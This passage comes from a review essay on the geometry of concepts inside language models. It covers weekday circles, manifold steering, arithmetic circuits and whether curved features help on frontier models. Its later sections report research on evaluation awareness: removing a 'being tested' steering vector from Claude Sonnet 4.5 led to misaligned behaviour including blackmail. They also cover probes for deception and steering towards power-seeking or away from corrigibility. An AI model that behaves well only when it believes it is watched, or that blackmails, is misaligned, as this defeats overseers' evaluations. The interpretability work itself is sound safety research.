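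A second experiment partly addresses this objection. Wurgaft and colleagues started from a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring them to lie on the activation curve. The paths they found were closer to the activation curve than straight lines were, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.78 against 0.23 for letters. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24. The activation curve is therefore close to the path that produces natural outputs for weekdays, months and letters, but less close for ages.

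The method also worked for an arrangement the model could only have learned from the prompt. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and showed the model a long random walk between neighbouring squares. The model's activations formed a curved sheet, and moving them along one dimension of the sheet changed the predicted column while leaving the row nearly unchanged.

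In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a model's beliefs about a distribution. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true distribution. Its activations formed one curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700 and another as the standard deviation varied from 20 to 200. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions stayed too spread out for roughly another 300 numbers.

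To steer the model, the researchers took activations for a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, and moved them towards those for a mean of 700. On a straight path, the predicted mean reached 500 as intended, but the predictions became much more spread out, even though the standard deviation was meant to stay at 100. When they followed the curve instead, the standard deviation stayed closer to 100.

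Normal distributions don't by themselves require a curve here. The log-probability of a number n under a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

nμ/σ² − n²/2σ² + a constant that doesn't depend on n

which changes linearly with μ. Averaging the log-probabilities for means of 300 and 700 gives a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same spread. Sarfati and colleagues steered at the last layer, where only a normalisation step and a linear map remain before the logits. If the model's predictions were exactly normal, a straight path could have worked apart from the normalisation. The spread probably increases because of that step, or because the model's predictions depart from a normal distribution in the tails. The result is still a good reason to follow the measured curve when steering, but it is weaker evidence that the curve is part of how the model represents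 a mean.

Steering experiments measure how well a shape works as a control, not how much of the model's normal computation depends on it, since a researcher can also steer a model with vectors that it never produces on its own. Sarfati and colleagues limit their conclusions to numerical settings, because continuous quantities are harder to identify in ordinary language.

### A calendar circle that the sum doesn't use

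The calendar circles seem well suited to modular arithmetic, and small transformers trained only on modular addition learn to use circles for it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B does the same when asked "What month is six months after August?" and found that it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February.

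They located the calculation by training small subspaces that they could swap between prompts with a predictable effect. Just before the perceptron in layer 18, they could change the starting month or the offset at the last token with more than 95 per cent success. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, but they could now swap the answer almost perfectly. The perceptron in layer 18 therefore combines the two inputs. They found no reliable circle for the answer at the last token right after the perceptron, and one appeared there only in layers 22 to 25.

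The researchers then swapped activations between different tasks. When they moved the result of "6+8=" into a prompt about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it answers ordinary month questions. When they moved the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Across swaps in this direction, it gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100 in more than 60 per cent of cases, and never gave a month.

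Totals of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both correspond to March. They would be the same point on a circle of twelve months, so the model can't be storing the total on that circle. For months questions that the model answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", the swap still recovered the correct total (30 in this case) 63 per cent of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total back to a month.

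The model still uses circles to do the addition, but they are the ones it uses for ordinary numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 on ordinary addition, then used the probes to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. They had to enlarge the circles tenfold to get a strong effect, which suggests that later layers also use information outside these circles.

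They traced the addition to 28 of the perceptron's neurons, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's total. Switching these off reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others in the same perceptron reduced it only to 86 per cent. Two of the 28 track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. This is direct evidence that the small dials sharpen the answer from the large ones.

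These results are compatible with the circle patches by Engels and colleagues. Their patch acted at the token for the day or month, where the circle encodes which one it is for later layers to use. Llama 3.1 8B appears to represent the input and the output on the calendar circle but compute the sum on other circles. A patch on the input circle would change the answer in the same way whether the model then rotated the point or looked up a number. However, the two studies used different models and prompts, and Feucht and colleagues caution that the mechanism may not extend beyond Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested only forward addition, and questions such as "How many months are there between July and September?" might use the circle differently.

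The same shape can also occupy different directions in different tasks. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) compared how a model adds and subtracts numbers given as text or as images. Copying the relevant subspace directly from one of these four conditions to another recovered only 45.5 per cent of the causal effect on average, but rotating and rescaling it first raised this to 91.4 per cent. A failed patch may therefore mean only that the researcher used the wrong axes. Similar plots don't show that two representations have the same function, and the paper concludes that only interventions can show this.

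### From a few tasks to a share of behaviour

None of these studies reports what share of a model's behaviour depends on the shapes studied, and their results can't be added up to give that share. The tasks are calendar sums, arithmetic with small numbers, line breaks, a few ordered lists and random number sequences. Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the language models in the main experiments have at most 8 billion parameters.

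The percentages also measure only the effects of narrow changes to a prompt. When the helix recovers 86 per cent of the effect for addition, the two prompts differ only in the first number. The plus sign, the second number and the instructions are the same in both, so they contribute nothing to the total the helix is meant to explain. Replacing a sentence in a news article would change the topic, the people, the tone and the grammar at once. A helix could account for most of the effect of changing a number in the article but hardly any of the effect of replacing the sentence.

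The character-count curve could be essential to line-breaking and still barely affect the average loss, because fixed-width line breaks may be rare in ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues put the average token at about four characters, so text with 80-character lines has about one line break every 20 tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that one document in a hundred has a fixed line width, and that deleting the curve raises the loss at line breaks by 2 nats. If nothing else changed, the average loss over all text would rise by only 0.001 nats. A similar calculation would presumably apply to questions about the day after tomorrow.

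The shares of different shapes can also overlap. To decide on a line break, the model needs the character count, the line width and the length of the next word. If deleting any one of these ruins the prediction, each appears to be responsible for all of it, and the three shares add up to 300 per cent. Backup routes cause the opposite error, making a share look too small. GPT-2-small still nearly always preferred the correct name after researchers removed all fifteen name features. A total for a whole model would need a rule for dividing credit among the shapes, or an experiment that removes all the known shapes together.

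Open-ended text also lacks the known answers that make these experiments possible. If a researcher changes the model's representation of "August" to that of "September", the correct reply moves by one month, and it is easy to check whether the model's reply did too. But if the researcher moves the representation of a paragraph about a contract dispute a short distance along some curve, there is no agreed correct reply to compare with the model's. The researcher would have to use a general measure, such as the change in prediction loss, and these measures have their own problems with rare behaviours.

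Researchers could still measure the shapes' effect on predictions directly, using ordinary text. They could take the same joint fit that would give the shapes' share of variance, delete the fitted shapes while the model runs, and record how much each prediction changes. They would also need to delete random subspaces of the same size for comparison, since a plane that holds a circle may also hold parts of many other features. Gurnee and colleagues considered this risk acceptable for character count because that curve is active on nearly every token, so other features are less likely to share its space. The weekday circle is active far less often, and for shapes like it, removing only the fitted points, and only on tokens where the concept is present, would be safer.

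This experiment might find that the shapes affect more predictions than a list of tasks would suggest. Feucht and colleagues found that the same 28 neurons handle numbers, months, weekdays and hours, so one set of number circles supports at least four kinds of question. If the model also uses these circles for prices, ages, page numbers and sports scores, a handful of shapes could affect a noticeable share of predictions in text that contains numbers. The experiment would show how far this reuse extends and how little the shapes affect predictions in text without numbers.

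## Are the fitted shapes continuous, or separate points in a regular arrangement?

Patching and steering experiments assume the fitted shape, but researchers fit the weekday circle to only seven measured points. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* describes the activations as "seven clusters" in a circle. The researchers fit a one-dimensional path through these clusters, so the path between them is interpolated.

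The evidence can also include interpolated points. Wurgaft and colleagues compared distances along their activation curve with distances along the curve of output probabilities, and found a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays. They used seven measured points and 84 interpolated ones, four between every pair of days. Any two closed curves through seven evenly spaced points in the same order have roughly proportional distances, so the interpolated points add little evidence. The result for ages is more informative because it used averages for all 91 whole numbers from 10 to 100, with no interpolated points. The correlation was 0.999.

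Including the stretches between the days doesn't change the circle's share of the variance, which depends only on activations that occur, but it does make the description a stronger claim. A continuous circle implies that the model can represent any moment of the week, while seven points in a regular arrangement imply only seven values and a pattern of similarity among them. If the model never uses the space between the days, the circle is still a good summary of which days resemble each other, but most of its length doesn't correspond to anything in the model.

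Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, call the stronger claim the continuous manifold assumption. They argue that supporting it requires showing that some inputs naturally produce activations between those for individual days, and that these activations affect the model's behaviour as intermediate values should.

### "Very early" and "very late"

Engels and colleagues had noticed that no points lay between neighbouring days. To look for intermediate points, they gave Mistral 7B each of the seven days combined with "very early" and "very late", and projected the layer-30 activations onto the plane that best separated the plain day names. The "very early" points shifted towards the previous day and the "very late" points towards the next one. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects.

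This is evidence that activations can move away from the corners in a sensible direction. But the test included no phrases unrelated to time, so it can't show that time caused the shift, and it didn't measure whether the model uses the shifted position. Their sweep of positions inside and outside the circle doesn't settle the question either, because they recorded only the highest-scoring day at each position. That would divide the plane into wedges whether the underlying probabilities changed gradually or abruptly.

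### Sensitivity around the ring

Gupta and colleagues built the weekday ring the same way Wurgaft and colleagues did, but from sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train". Most of Gupta and colleagues' results come from Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 2, they moved the weekday token's activation around the ring in equal steps, then measured the change in the model's output at the end of the sentence.

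The output hardly changed while the activation was near one day, then changed rapidly as the activation moved toward the next. The same pattern appeared in the residual stream and grew stronger in later layers.

They also measured sensitivity directly. Let x be the layer-2 activation at the weekday token and y the layer-28 activation at the end of the sentence. The Jacobian J is the matrix of rates at which each coordinate of y changes with each coordinate of x, so a small change δ in x changes y by approximately Jδ. Its Frobenius norm,

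‖J‖ = √(Σ Jᵢⱼ²)

summarises the sensitivity to changes in all directions. Earlier research had found that ordinary activations tend to sit on plateaus, where small changes have little effect, separated by boundaries where the effect is large. A low norm therefore suggests a position that activations normally occupy.

Gupta and colleagues calculated the norm at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre. In Llama, the norm had seven minima, one at each day, which extended outwards like spokes. For points on the ring, the table gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

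| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction unrelated to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The seven minima in Llama are real but shallow, with the norm only 12 per cent higher between the days than at them. The much larger ratio along the ring is stronger evidence, because if the ring worked as an even scale in the model, equal steps along it would produce about equal responses. In GPT-2 XL, the contrast is modest along the ring and absent in the other directions.

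Layer 2 might still hold a continuous value, which later layers round to the nearest day because the output has to be a word. Gupta and colleagues partly guarded against this by choosing sentences that don't call for a day as the next word. Weekday names received about 2 per cent of the next-token probability in these sentences, compared with 74 per cent in the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used. When Gupta and colleagues excluded weekday names from the output altogether, the effect shrank but the seven peaks remained. The choice of output word therefore doesn't fully explain the effect, but the model could still be rounding for some other purpose. A separate question is whether any text produces activations between the days at all.

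### Clock times

A time of day is the most obvious candidate for a value between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues used the sentence "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock hours and all seven days, and read the activation at the weekday token. The largest principal component tracked the hour, while the second and third contained the weekday ring. The weekday plane contained only 0.2 per cent of the variation among the hour centroids.

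The remaining 0.2 per cent followed the pattern that Engels and colleagues reported, with early hours closer to the previous day and late hours closer to the next. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring worked as a continuous clock with noon at each day's centroid, 11 p.m. would lie about 24 degrees from that day's centroid. Phrases such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty" shifted the activations by similar amounts, which weakens the case that the small shifts represent time.

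Gupta and colleagues got clearer evidence by changing the model's activations on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculating the average hour it predicted. Moving the weekday activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They also made a change of the same size in the direction that separates "late" from "early" sentences, after removing that direction's component along the ring. This moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore responds to a representation of the time at this token, but position along the ring has almost no effect on the predicted hour.

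### Uncertainty and web text

An intermediate point could instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the pair of days and how strongly each prompt favoured one day over the other. They read the layer-28 activation at the final full stop.

The model could represent an even split between two days in at least three ways: with an activation on the arc between them, on the straight line between them, or on one day's spoke with a weaker signal. For days two apart, the first two would put the activation at the angle of the middle day, but the activations stayed about 0.2 days from the nearest spoke and moved inwards. Their average radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's, and across all separations the fall was 21 to 27 per cent. As the sentence came to favour the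 other day, most activations appeared on that day's spoke and moved outwards again. The researchers analysed the activations on each day's spoke separately, because averaging the two groups would have produced a point between the days, where few activations lie.

Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern for days two or three apart. For neighbouring days, where a continuous ring makes its most natural prediction, the spokes were too close for the two groups to separate cleanly.

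The broadest search used 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. Gupta and colleagues used about a third of them to locate the weekday plane at layer 28 and analysed the other 32,799. At first sight, the results favoured a continuous ring, because the points spread well into the gaps between days. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart.

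Most of this scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted the whole ring of seven days without rotating it. The researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This subtraction would not have removed movement around the ring, but the scatter fell to 0.23 and the activations formed seven distinct clusters.

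This covers far more kinds of context than a set of templates, but the activation at a day's name can't reflect the words after it, because the models studied here read from left to right. English often puts the time after the day, as in "Monday night". Gupta and colleagues also looked at later tokens in the web text, where the day was mostly hard to decode and the clusters shrank to about a tenth of their original radius.

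### Limits of the re-examination

Together, these results indicate that the weekday representation in Llama 3.1 8B is better described as seven discrete states than as a continuous shape. The sensitivity map is weaker evidence for this than the time-of-day intervention and the web text because, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, nobody yet knows what causes activation plateaus or whether low sensitivity reliably marks where activations lie.

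The evidence against continuity also comes from days of the week, a concept that was likely to look discrete. There are only seven days, and each name is a single token in all three models. At layer 2, the activation at a day's token has passed through few layers that could shift it away from one of seven values. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that days of the week may be especially prone to looking discrete, and they leave concepts such as colour to future work.

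Gupta and colleagues' sensitivity test also intervenes at a different point from the manifold steering experiments. Wurgaft and colleagues changed the activation at the last token of a question at layer 28, by which point they expected the model should have finished computing the geometry. Gupta and colleagues changed the activation at the weekday token in the sentence at layer 2. When they repeated the test on the arithmetic questions, the response again changed in steps when they steered the weekday token, but it changed smoothly when they steered the answer position at layer 28.

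Steering the answer position at layer 2 would not remove this difference, because the model hasn't computed the answer yet. A probe for the answer performed no better than guessing at that layer, and its accuracy did not exceed 80 per cent until layer 18. The two experiments therefore concern different representations, the day in the question and the day in the answer, so both results can be correct. However, a smooth response so close to the output is weak evidence that the model uses a continuous week in its earlier computation.

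Neither team whose conclusions are in question appears to have published a reply. Gupta and colleagues thank Josh Engels and Eric Michaud, who worked on the original weekday study, and Thomas Fel, who worked on manifold steering, for comments on a draft. The acknowledgment doesn't show whether the three agree with the paper.

### Concepts with values in between

Continuity is more plausible for concepts whose inputs can take many closely spaced values. For example, the character-count curve that Gurnee and colleagues found runs through 150 averages, so it depends much less on interpolation than a curve through seven days. The probes they trained to identify the count from single activations were typically off by about five characters, so the activations for 42 and 43 characters must overlap heavily. The weekday clusters in web text, by comparison, are about four times as far apart as their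 typical scatter. The model doesn't seem to store character counts as 150 separate states, even though they are whole numbers.

The belief distributions that Sarfati and colleagues studied are another strong candidate for a continuous shape, because a list of numbers can have any mean. The researchers trained probes to recognise nine means between 300 and 700, and found that neighbouring probes pointed in similar directions. They could also construct the probe for 350 by interpolating between those for 300 and 400. They point out that interpolation would not generally work for probes of unordered classes such as cats, dogs and horses.

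These probe tests distinguish an ordered arrangement from an unordered one, but they can't tell a continuous curve from regularly spaced points. If u(θ) is the unit vector at angle θ on a circle, then

u(θ − δ) + u(θ + δ) = 2 cos δ · u(θ)

so the sum of the Monday and Wednesday directions on a regular heptagon points exactly towards Tuesday. Seven isolated weekdays would pass the interpolation test. The better argument for continuity in this case is that inputs with intermediate means exist. A direct check would be to fit the curve on the nine means, then see whether lists with a mean of 325 or 475 land on it and whether sensitivity stays even along the way.

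The theory of representation manifolds doesn't settle the question either. Modell and colleagues describe a feature's value as only "potentially continuous", and their definition requires a set of values with distances between them, which seven separate days can satisfy. But their argument about path lengths adds up many small steps along the curve, and seven separate points don't provide small steps. That part of the theory therefore applies more naturally to character counts than to weekdays.

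### One object, two descriptions

Researchers can also describe a continuous curve with discrete parts. For example, ten dictionary features trace the character-count curve. Gurnee and colleagues call this a duality between features and manifolds. In the geometric description, the point on the curve nearest the activation represents the count, and the length of the activation's projection into the curve's subspace indicates the model's confidence. The two descriptions agree except for reconstruction error.

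The model's limited precision makes the continuous and discrete descriptions more similar. If the model is typically wrong by about five characters in either direction, it can distinguish roughly fifteen positions among 150 counts, which isn't far from ten overlapping features. Crosscoders of different sizes also found features with very similar ranges, so the division doesn't seem arbitrary. It isn't perfectly clean, though, because three features covered about the same range of 20 to 45 characters but responded differently to line width.

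The curve is a much simpler description of some computations. Consider how an attention head compares the character count with the line width. If ten features represent each quantity, a full account could need 100 interactions between pairs of features. In an idealised version of the curve, with n positions on a loop, the count i has coordinates

cos(2πki/n) and sin(2πki/n), for k = 1, 2, 3

and moving every position forward by ε characters means rotating the k-th plane by 2πkε/n. The single number ε then determines the whole operation. With n = 150 and ε = 5, the three rotations are 12, 24 and 36 degrees. The real curve is close to this ideal, as Fourier components like these explain at most 10 per cent less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

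Gurnee and colleagues call the extra interactions in the discrete description a "complexity tax". The weekday results show that the curve can also add complexity, because it describes intermediate values that the model may not use. By the earlier bit count, a weekday signal of varying strength takes 14 bits on a continuous ring but about 9.8 on one of seven spokes. The spokes can lie in the same plane as the ring, so the shorter description can keep the circular arrangement.

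The geometric description also takes more of a researcher's time. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they first studied line-breaking with probes and patching alone. They trained probes for the wrong quantities, including a mixture of token position and line width, and didn't expect the line width to be represented only at line breaks. An automatically learned dictionary gave them a starting point, although dozens of its features looked alike until the researchers tested them on text with controlled line widths. They could then build the curves because they could calculate the character count and line width for every token, which would be much harder for a concept with no obvious scale.

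## Is the geometric approach worth pursuing on frontier models?

Finding a curve usually takes more work than finding a single direction, and researchers disagree about whether the extra work will help people understand or control the most capable models. The answer depends on whether curved descriptions outperform straight ones on practical tasks, whether software can find the shapes with acceptable effort, and whether concepts that matter for safety, such as honesty, have shapes worth finding.

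### Three positions

Goodfire's researchers make the most ambitious case for geometry. They argue that a network's computations turn representations into new ones, so nobody can fully understand the computations without knowing how the network stores information. Trying to do so, they say, is like trying to work out how a laptop sorts numbers without knowing what bits are. They regard geometric structures as the network's data structures, so they consider understanding them to be on the "critical path" to predicting when models will fail and controlling them reliably.

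Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved features also explain three known weaknesses of SAEs. Separate training runs often learn different dictionaries, as we would expect if many sets of directions can cover the same curve. Steering with a single feature is unreliable because it pushes the activation off the curve. Automatic labels are often poor because each feature describes only a small part of the concept.

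Goodfire illustrates the labelling problem with the subspace for words that rhyme with "-ore". Reconstructing it takes 23 SAE features, whose automatic labels include words beginning with "Port", legal terms such as "Petitioner", and boundaries between XML tags. None of the labels is about rhyme, so someone reading them one by one would probably miss the pattern. The explanation for unstable dictionaries is less certain, because an SAE can also split two overlapping but unordered properties in more than one way.

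In 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind shifted its focus from reverse-engineering whole networks to a more pragmatic approach. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends judging methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for goals on future ones. It also recommends starting with the simplest methods and developing complex ones only when those fail.

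The main example comes from Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness (the model's recognition that it is being tested), the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not beat it.

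According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), SAEs are good at suggesting explanations that researchers hadn't considered, but they do worse than steering vectors and linear probes at detecting or changing a concept that researchers can already name. Nanda's team had also expected probes built from SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

Curvature alone can't explain these losses, because steering vectors and linear probes are single directions too. Goodfire's account suggests that the losses may occur because an SAE feature covers only a short part of the distance between two states, whereas a vector built from two contrasting prompts covers all of it.

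The two positions overlap. Google DeepMind would welcome a complex method that verifiably works on an important task, and Goodfire accepts that steering vectors for truthfulness will work robustly if the geometry of truthfulness is linear. They disagree mostly about what to work on before anyone knows which methods will work. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objects that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Another replies that most progress by far is incremental. The Sonnet 4.5 work gives some support to both views. The researchers got a measurable result with a simple method, but they began because they were curious about what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in deployment.

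Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* presents a third view, that the arrangement of features matters but the field lacks the concepts to describe it. Suppose a researcher could describe 100 million features perfectly and say when each one is active. Someone else could use that description to build a substitute activation space, giving the same features random, nearly perpendicular directions. If a model could do less with the substitute, the description must have left something out. It would omit, for example, the order of the weekdays around their circle.

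According to the essay, the known examples may reflect a streetlight effect. Circles lie in planes, which are easy to plot, and earlier work on modular addition had prepared researchers to notice them. The rest of the structure might need a separate explanation for each shape, a general theory that supplements superposition, or a theory that replaces it, in which SAE features are only clusters in a space organised by meaning.

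The streetlight argument explains why researchers might have missed other structures, but it isn't evidence that those structures exist. Later work also weakens the essay's main example. The essay treats the circular order as something beyond correlations between features, but Karkada and colleagues derived the order of the months from correlations between words. Their result suggests that the geometric approach supplements superposition more than it replaces it.

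### Straight and curved steering

Steering replaces an activation at a particular layer, so the output depends on where the activation ends up, not on the path it took. The straight and curved paths that Wurgaft and colleagues compared had the same endpoints. If a researcher wants to change "this is a test" to "this is not a test", reaching the right endpoint may be enough.

Curvature matters more when the researcher needs an intermediate value. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict the frames of a game in which a car climbs a hill, then steered the network's representation of the car's position. When they steered along a straight line, the predicted frames showed a blurred car that suddenly jumped to its destination, but when they followed the fitted curve, the car moved smoothly. They also report more orderly position probabilities along the curve, but they calculated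 these from the activation's distance to the average activation for each position, so the frames are better evidence.

Curvature also matters when the same vector has to work from many starting points. If the weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle, the vector that turns Monday into Tuesday moves Thursday about 18 degrees back towards Wednesday and well outside the circle, rather than to Friday. The speaker in *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up* similarly says that finding a direction from contrasting prompts only really works for binary concepts.

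Steering vectors can be unreliable even for behaviours that look binary. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines contrastive activation addition. This method pairs each question with an answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, then calculates a vector from the differences in activations. Braun and colleagues found in 2025 that these differences point in scattered directions for many behaviours, so a single vector may represent few of those differences well.

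The most relevant comparison comes from Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, who tested a curved method on behaviours such as power-seeking. They use polynomial kernel PCA, which in effect adds products of coordinates such as x² and xy before finding the main directions of variation. A circle satisfies x² + y² = 1, which is a linear equation in x² and y², so some curved sets become flat. If φ maps an activation x into this new space, the steered activation is

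φ⁻¹(φ(x) + αz) + r

where z is the direction between the averages of the two classes, α is the strength and φ⁻¹ is an approximate inverse. The remainder r = x − φ⁻¹(φ(x)) restores whatever the mapping lost, so a strength of zero leaves the activation unchanged.

They compared this with adding a straight vector in two models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. The first four rows show the increase in the probability of choosing the matching multiple-choice answer, in percentage points. The last four show the increase in an AI judge's score, out of 100, for open-ended answers.

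| Target | Llama, curved | Llama, straight | Phi, curved | Phi, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

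The curved method won ten of the sixteen comparisons, tied one and lost five, although the abstract describes it as consistently better. It did best on the multiple-choice questions, where it won seven of eight. For open-ended answers from Llama, it lost three of four, and for rudeness it had less than a third of the straight vector's effect.

The straight baseline for Phi may also have been weak. It changed each of the four multiple-choice behaviours by less than 3 points, even though straight vectors raised the judge's scores by 61 to 90 points in the same model. A different layer or strength might have narrowed the gap. Choosing a power-seeking answer on a questionnaire is also quite different from seeking power during a task.

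It's also unclear whether the curved method did better because the concepts are curved. The curved method adjusts its direction and size to the starting point, while the baseline applies one vector everywhere. When Raval and colleagues divided the activations for corrigibility into clusters, each cluster had a different best straight vector. A baseline with one straight vector per cluster would be fairer and would show how much of the gain comes from adapting to the starting point.

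Their separate measure of curvature is inconclusive. They trained autoencoders to compress the activations into a smaller space, then divided the length of the shortest path between two points, measured in activation space, by the straight-line distance between their compressed codes. They interpret ratios well above 1 as evidence of curvature. But a flat space would also give a ratio of 3 if the autoencoder shrank it to a third of its size. Measuring both distances in activation space would avoid this problem.

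A more promising result may help predict when the curved method will work better. Raval and colleagues measured whether the method moved activations further when they had further to go. The rank correlation was between 0.38 and 0.54 for power-seeking, self-awareness and wealth-seeking, the three targets where the curved method clearly beat the straight vector in Llama, and below 0.15 for the other five. The result covers only eight targets and needs repeating, but researchers could use such a check to decide where a curve is worth the effort.

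*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) lists other non-linear methods, including some that rotate activations on a sphere and others based on differential equations. Even if these outperform straight vectors, that wouldn't show that a particular concept lies on a curve, because a flexible method can adapt to the starting point for other reasons. None of the comparisons described here tests a curved method on evaluation awareness in a frontier model. Google DeepMind's account of the Sonnet 4.5 work compares the vector only with SAEs.

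### Honesty, evaluation awareness and goals

Deception is the safety-relevant concept with the most direct evidence here. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments written by Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The best probes were more than 90 per cent accurate. To find further directions, the researchers repeatedly removed a probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe. They found about 20 directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in some larger models.

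The number of directions the procedure finds doesn't measure the dimension of the region deception occupies in activation space, so a high count need not mean that the region is complicated. For any yes-or-no label, removing a single direction, the difference between the two class averages, makes the averages equal, and then no linear score can differ between the classes on average. The procedure finds many directions because each probe is only partly aligned with that difference. If a probe has a cosine of 0.5 with it, removing the probe's direction leaves 87 per cent of the difference. If every later probe has the same cosine with what remains, 24 per cent is left after ten rounds.

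Different kinds of deception could also have different directions. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites evidence for this as a reason to use more expressive probes and more varied training data, but the newer probes it describes mainly add flexibility across tokens and layers. An attention probe, for instance, learns which token positions to read but can still use the same linear direction at each one. Such a probe might outperform a simple linear one whether or not the representation is curved.

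*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) could separate some of these explanations because its design includes ordinary linear probes, a probe that uses a flat plane to separate truth from polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negative), and probes with controlled non-linear interactions. If the plane worked best, deception would need two dimensions but not a curve. The design also includes a new linear probe trained on half of each test dataset and tested on the other half. If this probe succeeds where one from another dataset fails, the information is linearly readable but its direction changes with the context. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) also questions whether known directions for truth and honesty represent stable concepts. If they don't, more varied training data might help more than a curved probe.

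The representation of refusal may also need more than one direction without being curved. Google DeepMind gives the single-direction account of refusal as an example of a testable claim, because it predicts that removing the direction will make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Raval and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of refusal by Wollschläger and colleagues, which used cones that each contain a range of directions.

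The Sonnet 4.5 work shows that a single direction can be useful for studying evaluation awareness, but it doesn't show that the direction captures the whole concept. Google DeepMind reports that several steering vectors completely stopped the model from saying it was being tested without causing it to blackmail, the misaligned behaviour that another vector had revealed. Those vectors therefore differ from the other one in a way that affects behaviour, but Google DeepMind doesn't say whether the difference involves curvature, several flat dimensions or side effects.

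Existing theories suggest that many of these concepts may be flat. If a model assigns a probability to being tested, belief-state geometry predicts a straight segment between certainty that it is being tested and certainty that it isn't. With more possibilities, such as a public benchmark, an internal audit and a real user, the beliefs would form a flat simplex. Ripples are useful when a model must distinguish many nearby values using few dimensions, as with character counts. It's hard to see why a model would need to distinguish a 60 per cent suspicion from a 62 per cent one.

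Goals are a harder case because they can vary in object, time horizon, priority and conditions, and different goals may share few of these scales. The co-occurrence theory gives little reason to expect a compact curve for a concept with many independent scales. But Bhalla and colleagues' manifold for political bias suggests that we can't rule out shapes for abstract concepts by intuition alone. None of the studies described here measures the shape of a model's goals.

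### The cost of searching automatically

Linear methods are strongest at controlling concepts that researchers can already name. Automatic geometry searches are more likely to be useful for discovery, where Nanda thinks SAEs have also done well. A pipeline that finds groups such as the one for "-ore" rhymes could suggest hypotheses that nobody would have thought to test.

Grouping SAE features by when they are active takes much more computation and memory as dictionaries grow, because the number of pairs rises with the square of the number of features. A dictionary of 10 million features would have about 50 trillion pairs, more than 90,000 times as many as the one Bhalla and colleagues searched. Storing one four-byte number for every pair would take about 200 terabytes. Researchers can't keep only the pairs that are active together, because features that cover different parts of one curve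 may never be.

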